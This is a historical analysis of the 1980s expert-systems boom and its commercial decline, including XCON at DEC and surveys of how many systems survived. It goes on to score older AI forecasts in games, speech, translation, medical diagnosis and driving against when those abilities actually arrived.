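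The advantage lasted only until cheap ordinary processors caught up, as they did with Japan's inference machines. Johnson and colleagues credit the workstation maker Sun with showing that developers didn't need an expensive special machine for AI. Once Lisp ran well on Sun's computers, customers who wanted the language no longer had to buy the special hardware. A company called Lucid sold versions of Lisp for most of the main computer brands.

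Cost sped up the decline. In 1985 a sophisticated tool could cost $80,000, plus another $30,000 for a workstation that only one person could use at a time. A company that wanted 50 employees to use the finished system couldn't buy a Lisp machine for each of them. It also wanted the system to read customer records and other data usually kept on a mainframe. Phillips says computer departments had to build the connection to the mainframe themselves, often without anyone who knew Lisp.

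INPUT saw this problem early. In the same report as its optimistic forecast, it urged vendors to write software for the computers their customers already owned, because the customers' staff knew those machines and their data was on them. This advice held up better than the forecast, as by 1989 companies were standardising on tools that ran on both mainframes and personal computers. Texas Instruments made Lisp machines and its own expert-system tools, but its instructors were teaching a rival's product.

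Lisp Machines Inc., Symbolics's early competitor, went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics suffered what Ovum called a "dramatic reversal of fortunes". By early 1990 it was recovering slightly by putting more effort into software, but it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

### What became of the software companies

The four best-known vendors of expert-system tools were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, which the press called the "Gang of Four". Researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon helped found three of them, and Inference's technical founder had worked at a University of Southern California research institute. By 1986 the four companies had raised more than $70 million in total.

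Investors had high expectations for expert-systems companies such as Teknowledge, which twenty people, including Feigenbaum, founded in 1981. General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of it in 1984, and it went public in March 1986 at 81 times its annualised earnings. Its salespeople demonstrated its cheaper tool with a program that chose wine for a meal, which didn't impress corporate buyers. Rivals then cut prices, and by 1988 one small company was selling a basic tool for $99, while Teknowledge charged thousands. Teknowledge lost $10 million that year on revenue of $14 million and merged with a maker of factory computer systems.

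Phillips thinks these companies misjudged what they were selling. Their investors wanted a software product, because each additional copy costs almost nothing to produce. But few customers could build a useful expert system without help, so vendors had to provide consultants, and consulting revenue grows only as fast as a company hires people. Inference's consultants produced most of its revenue and all of its profit from 1988 to 1990.

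Expert systems could still pay for themselves. The vendor Inference helped American Express build a program that advised staff on whether to approve unusual purchases, and the savings in staff time alone gave an annual return of 45% to 67% on the investment. But vendors struggled because they couldn't easily turn a successful project for one customer into a product for others.

All four companies survived, but not as the businesses their investors had funded. IntelliCorp made nearly $1 million in 1989, its last profitable year, and a $34 million sale of the company fell through in 1991. It later moved into software for running large businesses. Inference split in 1995, and the part that kept the name sold software for call centres. Teknowledge was profitable again by the end of 1994, with different products. Carnegie Group lost its defence business in 1992 and sold shares to the public in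 1995. The British company Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998.

Phillips interviewed more than twenty people from the industry, many of whom had reason to blame management or the market rather than their technology. Her account of the business mistakes is convincing, but it can't show that better managers would have made the forecasts come true. Vendors that avoided Lisp and understood corporate computing did better for a while, but they didn't build a billion-dollar market either.

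### Harmon's forecasts for 1989 and 1990

Unusually for a market analyst, Harmon published scores for his own forecasts. Of his 11 predictions for 1989, he counted eight as right, one as mostly right and two as wrong. But these were mainly statements about trends, such as "the overall market will grow slowly". He left his numerical projections out of the score and compared them with results elsewhere in the same issue.

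| Type of tool | Projected sales for 1989 | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 70,000 copies | Fewer; income fell from $11 million to $6.5 million |
| Mid-sized tools | 7,000 copies | About 4,500 |
| Mainframe tools | 400 copies, $25 million | 237 copies, $22 million |
| Lisp-based tools | 1,100 copies, $23 million | 970 copies, $22.5 million |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 200 copies, $6 million | More than 200 copies, about $6 million |

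Four of the five projections for copies sold were too high, three of them by a wide margin. The income projections were closer, though Harmon considered his income figure for the last category very unreliable.

He also graded his own predictions leniently. He had predicted that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear in 1989", and he marked this as right even though, by his own estimates, sales of Lisp-based tools rose from 900 to 970 copies. Part of the rise came from moving two products into the category, but at 970 copies the tools were not close to disappearing. He was right about the direction but expected the change too soon, and the market forecasts he meant to correct had the same fault.

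Harmon decided to make his predictions for 1990 "more specific and less conservative". He predicted that almost everyone would be saying "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems" by the end of the year. The Computer History Museum's catalogue shows that he renamed the newsletter *Intelligent Software Strategies* with its seventh issue of 1990. But the December issue still used "expert systems" freely, so the prediction was wrong. He also expected a large Japanese or European software house to buy an American Lisp vendor. By December an acquisition had gone the other way, with the American company Inference buying the British toolmaker Expertech.

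His most important prediction was that "the AI winter is over". He thought the weak vendors had gone or were failing, and that those with good products would soon have several prosperous years. He had some evidence for this, since companies were buying site licences and his estimate of tool income was rising. Three months earlier, White (1989) had given a much less confident account to a conference in *Artificial Intelligence Markets*. White, a director at INPUT, had interviewed 40 users of expert systems, mostly in finance. He summed up their future plans as "uncertain" and described the technology as being in "search for a home".

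Harmon thought AICorp and Aion, which sold the leading mainframe tools, were the two best-placed companies. They did well at first, and AICorp raised $21.4 million in a June 1990 share sale that valued it at $80 million. But in 1992 the two merged to form Trinzic, which soon turned to software for analysing large stores of business data. Platinum Technology, a larger software firm, took over Trinzic in 1995. Carnegie Group had eight profitable quarters in a row by 1992, shortly before it lost its defence work.

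Harmon's prediction was wrong for the industry as a whole, though a few vendors had a couple of good years. It was also wrong for the wider field, since membership of the American AI association didn't level off until about 1996.

The pessimists whom Ovum argued against in 1988 came closer than Ovum did. Ovum had forecast a sector that customers would value for its "distinctiveness", while the pessimists expected conventional programming tools to absorb expert systems as little more than an optional extra. The pessimists' forecast roughly came true when rule-processing became a standard feature of database software.

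## Were expert systems adopted, and did they last?

Many large companies tried expert systems in the 1980s, and some of these programs saved a lot of money. But most companies never came to depend on them, and most of the early commercial systems were out of use by 1992. Rule-based software became common later, though usually for simpler work than advocates of expert systems had in mind.

### What the advocates expected

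Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Penny Nii made the case for using expert systems in business in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), which collected success stories ranging from steel furnaces to building cost estimates. They wrote that Europe had a few "rabbits" and America many "buffaloes", while the "elephants" had yet to evolve. A Los Angeles Times reviewer (1988) thought the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked.

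Feigenbaum told a British newspaper that he and his coauthors had wanted to include some failures in their book but couldn't find any. This isn't surprising, because they had mostly interviewed people who built or championed successful systems. One reviewer, who worked for a company in the book, pointed out that some of the company's prototypes had never become useful systems.

The book's examples suggest that other companies would follow, but the book gives no deadline or way to test this. Two executives were more specific in Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* (1988). Ed Mahler of the chemical company Du Pont said it had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. IBM had 50, and its executive Herb Schorr expected the number to double each year for the next few years, which would have made 400 by 1991.

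Mahler's forecast is hard to score because the result depends on what counts as a system in use. In the book, a Du Pont executive mentions only seventy systems "in routine use". They were small programs that typically took a month to build and, the company said, saved $100,000 a year each. One industry estimate from the start of 1990 put the total for all companies at several hundred larger systems and several thousand smaller ones. If that was about right, 2,000 at Du Pont alone looks unlikely.

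The consultancy Butler Cox had also become more optimistic. In 1983 it had told clients not to expect a revolution within five years, but in 1987 it called the first chapter of its new report "an opportunity for business now" (Butler Cox, 1987). Its summary for managers, *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), predicted that computers would increasingly automate professional and technical work, as they had clerical work.

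The broad expectation behind all these statements was that an ordinary large company would run several expert systems. Paul Harmon, who had followed the market in his newsletter, said at a 2018 meeting of the industry's pioneers that this "hasn't panned out" (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018).

### XCON at Digital Equipment

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only commercially used expert system that companies could judge the technology by. Its success therefore influenced many of the forecasts.

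A customer who ordered a VAX computer from Digital Equipment (DEC) chose from thousands of parts, and a typical machine needed about 90. Some parts didn't work together, and others were easy to forget, such as the fillers that carry signals through unused slots. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed deliveries, and DEC had failed three times to automate the job with ordinary programs. In 1978 it started a joint project with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott of Yale).

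XCON took an order, added any missing parts and worked out where each part should go. Bobrow and colleagues paraphrase a typical rule: if the program is putting modules into a cabinet and has chosen the next one to try, and certain other conditions hold, it should check whether there is panel space for a component called a multiplexer.

The first version of XCON made mistakes, and DEC almost cancelled the project three times because people had expected an "instant expert". By 1986 DEC had invested more than 50 person-years in the system, and it was handling over 97% of orders for the VAX-11 range. The technical editors kept their jobs and spent more of their time on unusual orders.

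Time put the savings at $25 million a year, less than the $40 million DEC claimed. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* also gives $25 million and reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy. If it was handling 20,000 orders a year by then, $25 million would be a saving of $1,250 per order. This is plausible, since a VAX often cost more than $100,000 and a missing part could delay payment for the whole machine. But it is unclear whether either estimate of annual savings allows for the cost of upkeep, which grew with the number of rules.

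| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980, on delivery to DEC | About 750 |
| About a year later, when DEC's staff took over its maintenance | About 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | About 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of the first 2,500 or so rules that DEC added corrected or improved what XCON already did, according to Bobrow and colleagues. They attribute about 35% of the rules to new types of computer and 15% to new tasks, such as laying out cables.

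Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about twelve every working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly difficult to change, and DEC was already writing a successor in a new language, RIME.

DEC had not expected XCON's maintenance to require specialists. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, recalled in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system themselves. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

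*Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 paper by DEC's team, looks back on a decade of work. By then XCON was one of a group of related systems. It is unclear when DEC retired XCON. *What happened to Digital Equipment Corporation?* reports that the company lost money in every year but one from 1991 to 1996, and that its rival Compaq bought it in 1998. XCON was a success, since it did a job that ordinary programs had failed at and remained useful for years. But it was a poor guide to what other companies could expect, because few of them had a problem so valuable to solve or could devote 50 person-years to solving it.

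### How many systems survived?

The best evidence on survival comes from a study by Gill, who took an important subset of the commercial expert systems in a catalogue compiled in 1987 and collected detailed information on each by telephone. About a third were still thriving in 1992, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. If the rate of loss was constant, about 20% of the remaining systems were lost each year.

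The systems in the catalogue were probably more likely to last than most, because someone had thought them worth publicising. A prototype that failed within months was less likely to be listed. On the other hand, these were some of the first commercial systems, and many companies had built theirs with expensive early tools, so systems from 1990 may have lasted longer. It would also help to know how many ordinary business programs of the same age were gone by 1992, since companies replace those too.

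*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, published in 1996, used a different method and reported much more positive results. It searched publications and found records of 440 expert systems in use. It describes them as "indispensable tools for effective management" and reports that many had cut the time tasks took from days to hours, minutes or seconds.

The two results are compatible, because a system that worked in 1988 and was abandoned in 1990 can still have a published record. People also publish their successes more often than their failures. The 440 records show that expert systems could do useful work in many areas of business, but not what share succeeded or for how long. If these systems had survived at the rate Gill found, fewer than 150 would have been thriving five years later.

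Published counts can also be too low. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found in *Expert systems in UK business* that companies became more secretive as a project came closer to giving them a competitive advantage. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former stock analyst recalls a United Airlines speaker saying in 1984 that a flight-pricing system was earning the airline more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed this was a slip of the tongue, but others took it seriously, and United didn't discuss the system in public again for a long time.

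Even counts from the same period could differ widely. Buchanan's *Expert systems* (1986) listed about sixty systems in field tests or routine use. At about the same time, The Computer Museum in Boston told visitors in an exhibit that industry was using several hundred, for jobs such as canning soup and planning space missions. Both could be right, because Buchanan listed systems he could name and the museum gave a rough total.

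### What British users reported

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins did their survey around 1987 to update an earlier one for the Alvey programme. They visited fourteen of the fifteen organisations they approached. They chose companies that were likely to have interesting experience, and left out banks because they thought banks weren't ready to talk. This selection should have made expert systems look more common than they were.

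The most experienced teams had only eight to twelve systems in operation, and only suppliers and giant corporations had such teams. A slightly larger group had two to five systems, and some well-known companies had none. Most of the systems were simple and had taken three months to two years of one person's time to build.

The survey forecast that the number of working systems in Britain "should, on a national basis, rise sharply within a year". Without a national count, we can't tell whether this was right, and even if the number had doubled, it could still have been small. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also wrote, correctly, that an imminent revolution in computing was unproven and would probably remain so for some years.

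In *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997) surveyed British organisations and found that they made very little use of expert systems, often only in routine roles. The twelve senior managers they interviewed generally thought that British companies might lose their competitive advantage if they neglected the technology.

This survey comes closer to measuring general adoption than a search for published successes does, because it asked organisations whether they used expert systems at all. It may still undercount use, since a manager may not know that the company's accounting or credit software contains a rule engine. Surveys of specialists can overcount it instead. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* (1993) questioned 74 knowledge engineers about benefits and the extent of use, but a company that had given up on expert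 systems would probably no longer have employed a knowledge engineer.

The surveys are reasonably consistent, given whom they left out. A few large companies built many systems, most organisations built few or none, and systems that worked at first often didn't last five years.

### Why specialists' knowledge was hard to collect

In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu's research laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message about expert systems he should take back to America. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting that the answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

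Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. It arises partly because specialists can't easily state what they know. For example, a baker might tell a knowledge engineer that a loaf is done after forty minutes. The engineer writes this down as a rule, then sees her take a loaf out after thirty-four. She has been going by the smell and the colour of the crust, which she hadn't thought to mention. Finding each such exception takes another interview, and "the right smell" is hard to turn into a condition a program can check.

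The knowledge may also be spread over several people. When Xerox built Pride, a program to help design the paper path in copiers, its developers found that some engineers could produce plausible designs but couldn't analyse whether they would work, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The project therefore needed two consulting experts. In Britain, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins warned that managers tended to nominate a specialist at head office, who might have no recent experience of the work, and that managers could be surprised to learn how their staff really did it.

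These difficulties also explain why selling expert-system shells was a weak business, since buyers still had to supply the expensive part themselves. Feigenbaum said in 2018, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

### Why systems failed outside their rules

Brittleness had a similar cause, since specialists rarely mention what everyone knows. For example, a program that plans deliveries might have rules about road lengths and lorry sizes but none about timetables. If its map showed a ferry crossing as a stretch of road, the program could send a driver to an island at three in the morning because that was the shortest route, a mistake that a new driver would notice.

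An engineer who commented on the *AI memories* post encountered expert systems in the mid-1990s, when they competed with his employer's software for diagnosing faults in computer networks. He recalls that they gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their knowledge, and that the best of them could process only a couple of network changes per second. He worked for a competitor, so he may have remembered the worst examples, but his description matches what researchers had reported since MYCIN.

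Brittleness did less harm where a company could control a program's inputs. XCON processed only orders for DEC's own computers, made from parts in DEC's database. Companies didn't have this control over programs that dealt with the public or with a changing network.

### Why upkeep became so expensive

Advocates had expected rules to be easy to maintain, since a developer could add one without rewriting the rest of the program, but rules affect each other. Suppose a configuration program has a rule that puts the next module in a free slot. A developer then adds a rule that the slot beside a hot module must be empty. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the program may never finish, because the new rule keeps emptying the slot and the old rule keeps filling it.

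The same commenter helped DEC take over XCON and remembers similar trouble there. When McDermott added rules after talking to an expert, the program would often go into a loop, and it took hours to find out why. The developers eventually added a kind of clock that forced rules to run in a fixed order. This made XCON more reliable but removed much of the advantage of letting the program choose which rule to apply. This is one person's recollection from about thirty years later, though it is consistent with DEC's decision to write a new rule language.

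The burden of upkeep depended on the size of the system and how fast its subject changed. A program that diagnoses faults in one machine may need few changes until the machine is scrapped, while a program that applies tax law must be updated every year. If half the rules in a 100-rule system change each year, the specialist who supplied the rules could make the changes at a rate of about one a week. This is why D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins could report that upkeep was much less of a burden than for large conventional programs, while DEC found it a serious problem.

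Later developers found a partial solution. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a system for configuring telephone equipment at AT&T. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, but PROSE's developers described the products themselves instead of the steps for configuring them. For example, one shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit board share, so the number of one kind can't exceed seven minus the number of the other. This stays true whatever order the program works in. The software could also check new statements for contradictions. Getting a specification to the factory had taken seven to fourteen days, and PROSE could do it at the push of a button.

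### Was the technology or the management at fault?

Gill concluded that the most important reasons the systems he traced fell out of use seemed to be managerial. Users didn't accept the system, its developers left, the company couldn't manage the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Most of the systems that fell out of use did not do so because they had missed their technical or economic goals.

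Some of these causes aren't specific to AI. A new director can cancel any project, and staff resist many kinds of software. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that senior management gave little direction, and thought large projects were at greater risk mainly because of how people reacted to them.

But two of Gill's causes are closely connected to how expert systems worked. If only a program's developer can safely change its rules, the rules go out of date and the program becomes useless soon after the developer leaves. This could be described as either a staffing problem or a maintenance problem. Gill's finding is good evidence that the systems worked when they were new, but weaker evidence that the technology was sound, since people who had built or sponsored a system had reason to blame the organisation.

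The pioneers were still arguing about this in 2018. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, thought an exceptional chief executive could have saved any of their companies. Lenat blamed tools that were too complicated for customers, who he recalled usually switched off the advanced features of one leading product. Harmon thought there had never been enough demand, because most companies needed something simpler. Schorr, who had expected the number of IBM's systems to double every year, suggested the technology may have been "premature".

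Harmon's explanation fits the evidence best. Sellers of cheap, mid-sized and mainframe tools all faded at about the same time, and they didn't all have the same kind of managers, so bad management can explain why particular companies failed but not the wider decline. Senator adds that demand was also weak because the problem an expert system solved was often only a small part of a professional's work. If a doctor spends a tenth of the day on diagnosis, a program that makes diagnosis instant frees only that tenth.

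### Does absorption count as success?

Companies eventually bought a lot of rule-based software, some of it from vendors that had sold expert systems. Several of these vendors searched for a new market in the 1990s and then began to sell "business rules", which were the subject of large conferences around 2008 to 2010. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had a team of 300 people working on its rules. Neuron Data, which had sold expert-system tools since the 1980s, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac.

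By then few people called these products expert systems. In a later session of the 2018 meeting (Computer History Museum, 2020), the moderator asked whether anyone still used the term. One participant knew of conferences on the subject but hadn't been to any. Senator's counts of titles at a conference on working AI applications suggest the name faded gradually. The word "expert" appeared in 21 of 73 titles from 1989 to 1991, and in 10 of 51 from 1994 to 1996.

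Businesses came to make wide use of programs that apply if-then rules, so a prediction of only that would have been right. The contents page of Butler Cox's 1987 report lists "integration with mainstream data processing" and the convergence of databases and knowledge bases among future developments. Both happened, though the headings give no date.

The advocates had predicted that companies would go further and capture the judgment of their best specialists. Harmon pointed out that business-rules teams rarely did this. They took procedures from manuals and rulebooks and wrote them in a form that a computer could enforce. This is much easier than interviewing an expert, and it avoids most of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. For example, a rule can refuse a loan above the limit set by the bank's policy, as a careful clerk would have done, but it doesn't capture an experienced lender's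 sense that something about the application is odd.

The boundary isn't sharp. Tax software for home users replaces some of the work of a paid adviser, and Friedland counted it as an expert system. The American Express program for unusual purchases imitated skilled staff. Other programs, such as those for scheduling at the port of Singapore and on Hong Kong's railways, also worked at a specialist's level.

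Absorbed technology should count in a forecast's favor only when it does the job that the forecast described. By that test, forecasts that ordinary businesses would use rule-based software came true, but the forecast that a typical company would run several programs built from its specialists' judgment was wrong. Butler Cox's prediction about professional and technical work was partly right. Computers were doing a good deal of that work by 2026, but mostly with systems that learn from data, whereas the firm had presented expert systems as the start of the new era.

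## Which predicted machine abilities arrived, and when?

By December 2026, computers could do most of what AI researchers had predicted in the 1970s and 1980s, but the general versions of these abilities usually took three to seven times as long as forecast. Versions limited to one narrow task often arrived on time.

### The 1973 Delphi study

The broadest set of dated forecasts comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, researchers at Lockheed and SRI asked 41 AI specialists when each of a list of hypothetical products would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses were possible and desirable. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presented the study to that year's international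 AI conference. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) then reported the prototype dates to a wider audience of engineers.

The researchers started with 21 products. They put the list to a workshop of engineers from the San Francisco area, who played consultants advising an imaginary company on what to make first. The workshop agreed that 13 of the products were feasible and would probably be available within 15 years, or by about 1988. Neither a translator nor a self-driving car was among them. The 1974 article gives expected prototype dates for nine of the 13:

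- **Late 1970s:** a system that identifies people by voice, fingerprint or face.
- **About 1980:** an order taker that understands speech, an automatic diagnostician, an industrial robot with hand–eye coordination, and a universal game player.
- **Early 1980s:** a robot tutor, and an "automated intelligence system" that monitors incoming information and draws conclusions from it.
- **Mid-1980s:** a talking typewriter, and computer-controlled artificial organs.

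The deadlines here are 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1986, the latest years these phrases reasonably cover. Some descriptions are precise enough to score. For example, the typewriter had to keep up with normal speech and make no more mistakes than a human typist, and people had to be able to teach the game player a new game as they would teach a human opponent.

Firschein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise, and most ratings clustered around "moderately expert" because real specialists were more modest than novices. This made it hard to give more weight to the people who knew most, although the researchers tried to adjust for it.

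The researchers also listed unsolved problems that were hard to reconcile with their predicted dates. Theorem-proving programs got slower as they accumulated facts because they couldn't identify the relevant ones. Nobody knew how to make a program work out what "it" refers to in a remark about a car, a toy and a driveway, where the word means something different each time. The article describes machine perception as far from any satisfactory solution, yet predicts that a typewriter for ordinary speech would arrive about twelve years later. The researchers warned that people overestimate what is possible in the near future, but they published their dates without correcting for this tendency.

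### Reddy's undated challenges

In 1988 Raj Reddy, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon, set the field six challenges in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted a world-champion chess machine, a computer that makes mathematical discoveries, a telephone that translates conversations, a car that avoids accidents, a system that learns for itself, and a factory that can copy itself.

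These goals had no deadlines, so they have no delay ratios, but they are useful as tests. Reddy suggested testing the learning system by having it read a chapter of a first-year college textbook and answer the questions at the end. Language models could do this by 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on the AP Biology exam, a college-level test for American high school students. Nobody has built the self-copying factory.

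### Chess and other games

Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years took 40 years to come true, a delay ratio of 4. In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered three prizes for progress in computer chess through Carnegie Mellon. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, won $5,000 in 1983 for reaching master level. Deep Thought, built by students at Carnegie Mellon, won $10,000 in 1989 for playing at grandmaster level. IBM's Deep Blue team won the last prize, $100,000, in 1997 for beating Garry Kasparov.

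Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had worked on programs that imitated people by considering a few promising moves. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess. Grandmasters helped IBM tune how it judged positions, so expert knowledge mattered, but the machine would have been far weaker without its speed. Nine years later, ordinary buyers could get similar strength on a personal computer, when a program running on one beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

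The Delphi panel's game player was a harder target because it had to play chess, Go, bridge, Scrabble and Monopoly. The closest match is AlphaZero, which the Google subsidiary DeepMind announced in December 2017. It started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. If AlphaZero counts, the delay ratio is 44 ÷ 7, or about 6.3. A stricter standard would give a higher ratio, because AlphaZero didn't play bridge or Monopoly, and it needed separate training for each game and millions of practice games, which is not how people teach each other.

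### Speech recognition

In 1974 a machine could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 50 to 100 if the speaker said them one at a time. Engineers at Bell Laboratories wrote in IEEE Spectrum that speech recognition was not yet good enough for wide use, but that machines that replied in recorded words were already good enough.

The talking typewriter arrived much later than predicted. By about 1987 IBM had an experimental one with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, but the user had to pause after each word. Dragon Systems started selling a program for continuous dictation in 1997. It made more mistakes than a typist, and each user had to train it first. In October 2016 Microsoft reported that its software had an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the same as professional transcribers. IBM then found that careful transcribers could achieve a rate of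 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in 2017.

Using 2016 as the arrival date gives a delay ratio of 43 ÷ 13, or about 3.3. Counting Dragon's earlier product as good enough gives 24 ÷ 13, or about 1.8. The later date is fairer because the panel asked for a typist's accuracy, although millions of people found dictation useful before it reached that standard.

The order taker was easier because callers say a limited range of things. In 1974 such a system could handle about 500 items, and customers had to give code numbers for any others. The panel expected more capable prototypes by about 1980. In 1996 the stockbroker Charles Schwab introduced a telephone service that recognised the names of thousands of shares and funds and read out their prices. If this counts as a pass, the delay ratio is 23 ÷ 7, also about 3.3.

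Firschein and colleagues were right that a computer can't divide speech into words without knowing something about the language. "Ice cream" and "I scream", for example, sound almost the same. They expected the solution to require a formal account of grammar and meaning. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead had computers count how often words follow one another in large collections of text. After "a bowl of", "ice cream" is far more likely than "I scream", and a program can use this without knowing what ice cream is. Neural networks later learned both the sounds and the word patterns from examples, which produced the results of 2016.

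### Translation

American funding for machine translation collapsed after a critical government report in 1966, which may explain why the 13 products the workshop judged feasible didn't include a translator. The clearest dated target came from Japan's Fifth Generation committee, which in 1981 wanted 90% accuracy by about 1991.

Hand-written rules could already translate text on one narrow subject. In 1977 the Canadian government began using a system called Météo to translate weather forecasts from English into French, and it stayed in service for more than twenty years. It worked because forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few standard sentence types. Nobody managed to extend the same approach to newspapers or letters with comparable accuracy.

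General translation improved when researchers stopped writing rules. IBM showed around 1990 that a program could learn translation from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. In November 2016 Google switched its public service to neural networks for several languages, including Japanese. In tests on simple sentences, the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one. The committee never said how to measure 90% accuracy, so choosing 2016 as the arrival date is a judgement. That date gives a delay ratio of 35 ÷ 10, or 3.5.

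Researchers in Japan, Germany and the United States first demonstrated a laboratory version of Reddy's translating telephone in January 1993. Computers translated what they said on a three-way call, but they could only talk about registering for a conference. Skype offered spoken translation between English and Spanish to the public in late 2014. Reddy also wanted the translated speech to keep the character of the speaker's voice, and Google added this to calls on its Pixel phones in 2025, 37 years after his address.

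### Medical diagnosis

In 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would be a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect by 2000. The psychiatrist Jerrold Maxmen went further in *The Post-Physician Era* (1976), predicting that computers and a new kind of health worker would replace doctors in the twenty-first century. Maxmen's forecast could still come true by 2100, but there is little sign of it so far.

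Medicine attracted AI researchers early. In *AI in Medicine*, Shortliffe and Shah (2022) trace Stanford's work in the field to DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds. It listed every structure that fitted a compound's formula, then used chemists' rules to eliminate those that didn't match measurements of the compound's fragments. Shortliffe later developed MYCIN.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN, five specialists from Stanford's faculty and several less experienced people. Eight outside experts judged the recommended treatments without knowing that a computer had produced one set. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but they suggest it was about as good at choosing treatments for meningitis.

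Doctors never used MYCIN on the wards. A consultation took about half an hour of typing, because the program had no access to patients' records. It also needed a powerful computer. Shortliffe and Shah write that from 1973, medical AI groups across the United States shared a single machine at Stanford, which most of them reached by telephone. A hospital couldn't run a clinical service this way. These obstacles were mostly practical, so better rules wouldn't have removed them.

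Other programs, with narrower tasks, were used in patient care. PUFF, which Stanford researchers built with MYCIN's inference engine, interpreted lung tests at a San Francisco hospital. It got its data directly from the testing equipment, and doctors accepted about 85% of its reports without changes. PUFF was working by 1980, so the Delphi panel's forecast of an automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients was right for this one specialty. *Seeds of AI* (1980), a booklet from the US National Institutes of Health, described most such systems as immature but forecast that more would enter the real world "within the next few years". Companies soon had several in use, but few hospitals did.

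General diagnosis was much harder. INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered more than 500 diseases. In 1982 Randolph Miller and colleagues tested it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had 43 diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-I got 25 of them right, the patients' own doctors got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print got 35. In a 1994 comparison, four commercial programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, along with many irrelevant diagnoses.

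In 2018 the US drug regulator approved IDx-DR, the first program allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the image. It detects only one condition, eye damage caused by diabetes, and learned to recognize it in photographs partly from labelled examples. If the Delphi panel meant a machine that works without a doctor, its forecast has a delay ratio of 45 ÷ 7, or about 6.4.

In 2025, Microsoft again used the journal's difficult cases, this time to test a system built on language models. It solved about 85% of 304 cases, while practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without books, colleagues or the internet, so the comparison exaggerates the system's advantage over ordinary practice. Even so, its score shows that machines had become much better at general diagnosis since INTERNIST-I.

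Schwartz's forecast should be judged by whether doctors use computers rather than by how skilled the computers are. In 2025 the company OpenEvidence reported that more than 40% of American doctors consulted its AI system daily about patient care. If that is roughly right, computers became an extension of the doctor's intellect about 55 years after Schwartz wrote. He had allowed 30 years, so the delay ratio is 55 ÷ 30, or 1.8. His ratio is lower than the Delphi panel's mainly because he allowed much more time.

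### Driving

A self-driving vehicle reached DARPA's target of 80 km/h about a year late, and a later American target was met on time. A 1991 law called for the first fully automated road or test track to be operating by 1997. In August of that year, a group of companies, universities and officials demonstrated about twenty automated vehicles on a motorway near San Diego. Some followed magnets in the road, and others used cameras and radar.

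The success had almost no effect on ordinary drivers. The government stopped funding the programme within a year, and no country built a network of automated motorways. Driving on a closed lane with invited passengers was much easier than dealing with pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers. Few people would buy a special car before the roads existed.

Self-driving cars eventually arrived without special roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Its cars use detailed maps, laser sensors and software that learned from millions of miles of driving. But they still operate only in areas Waymo has chosen, and cars that can drive anywhere a person can are not yet in wide use.

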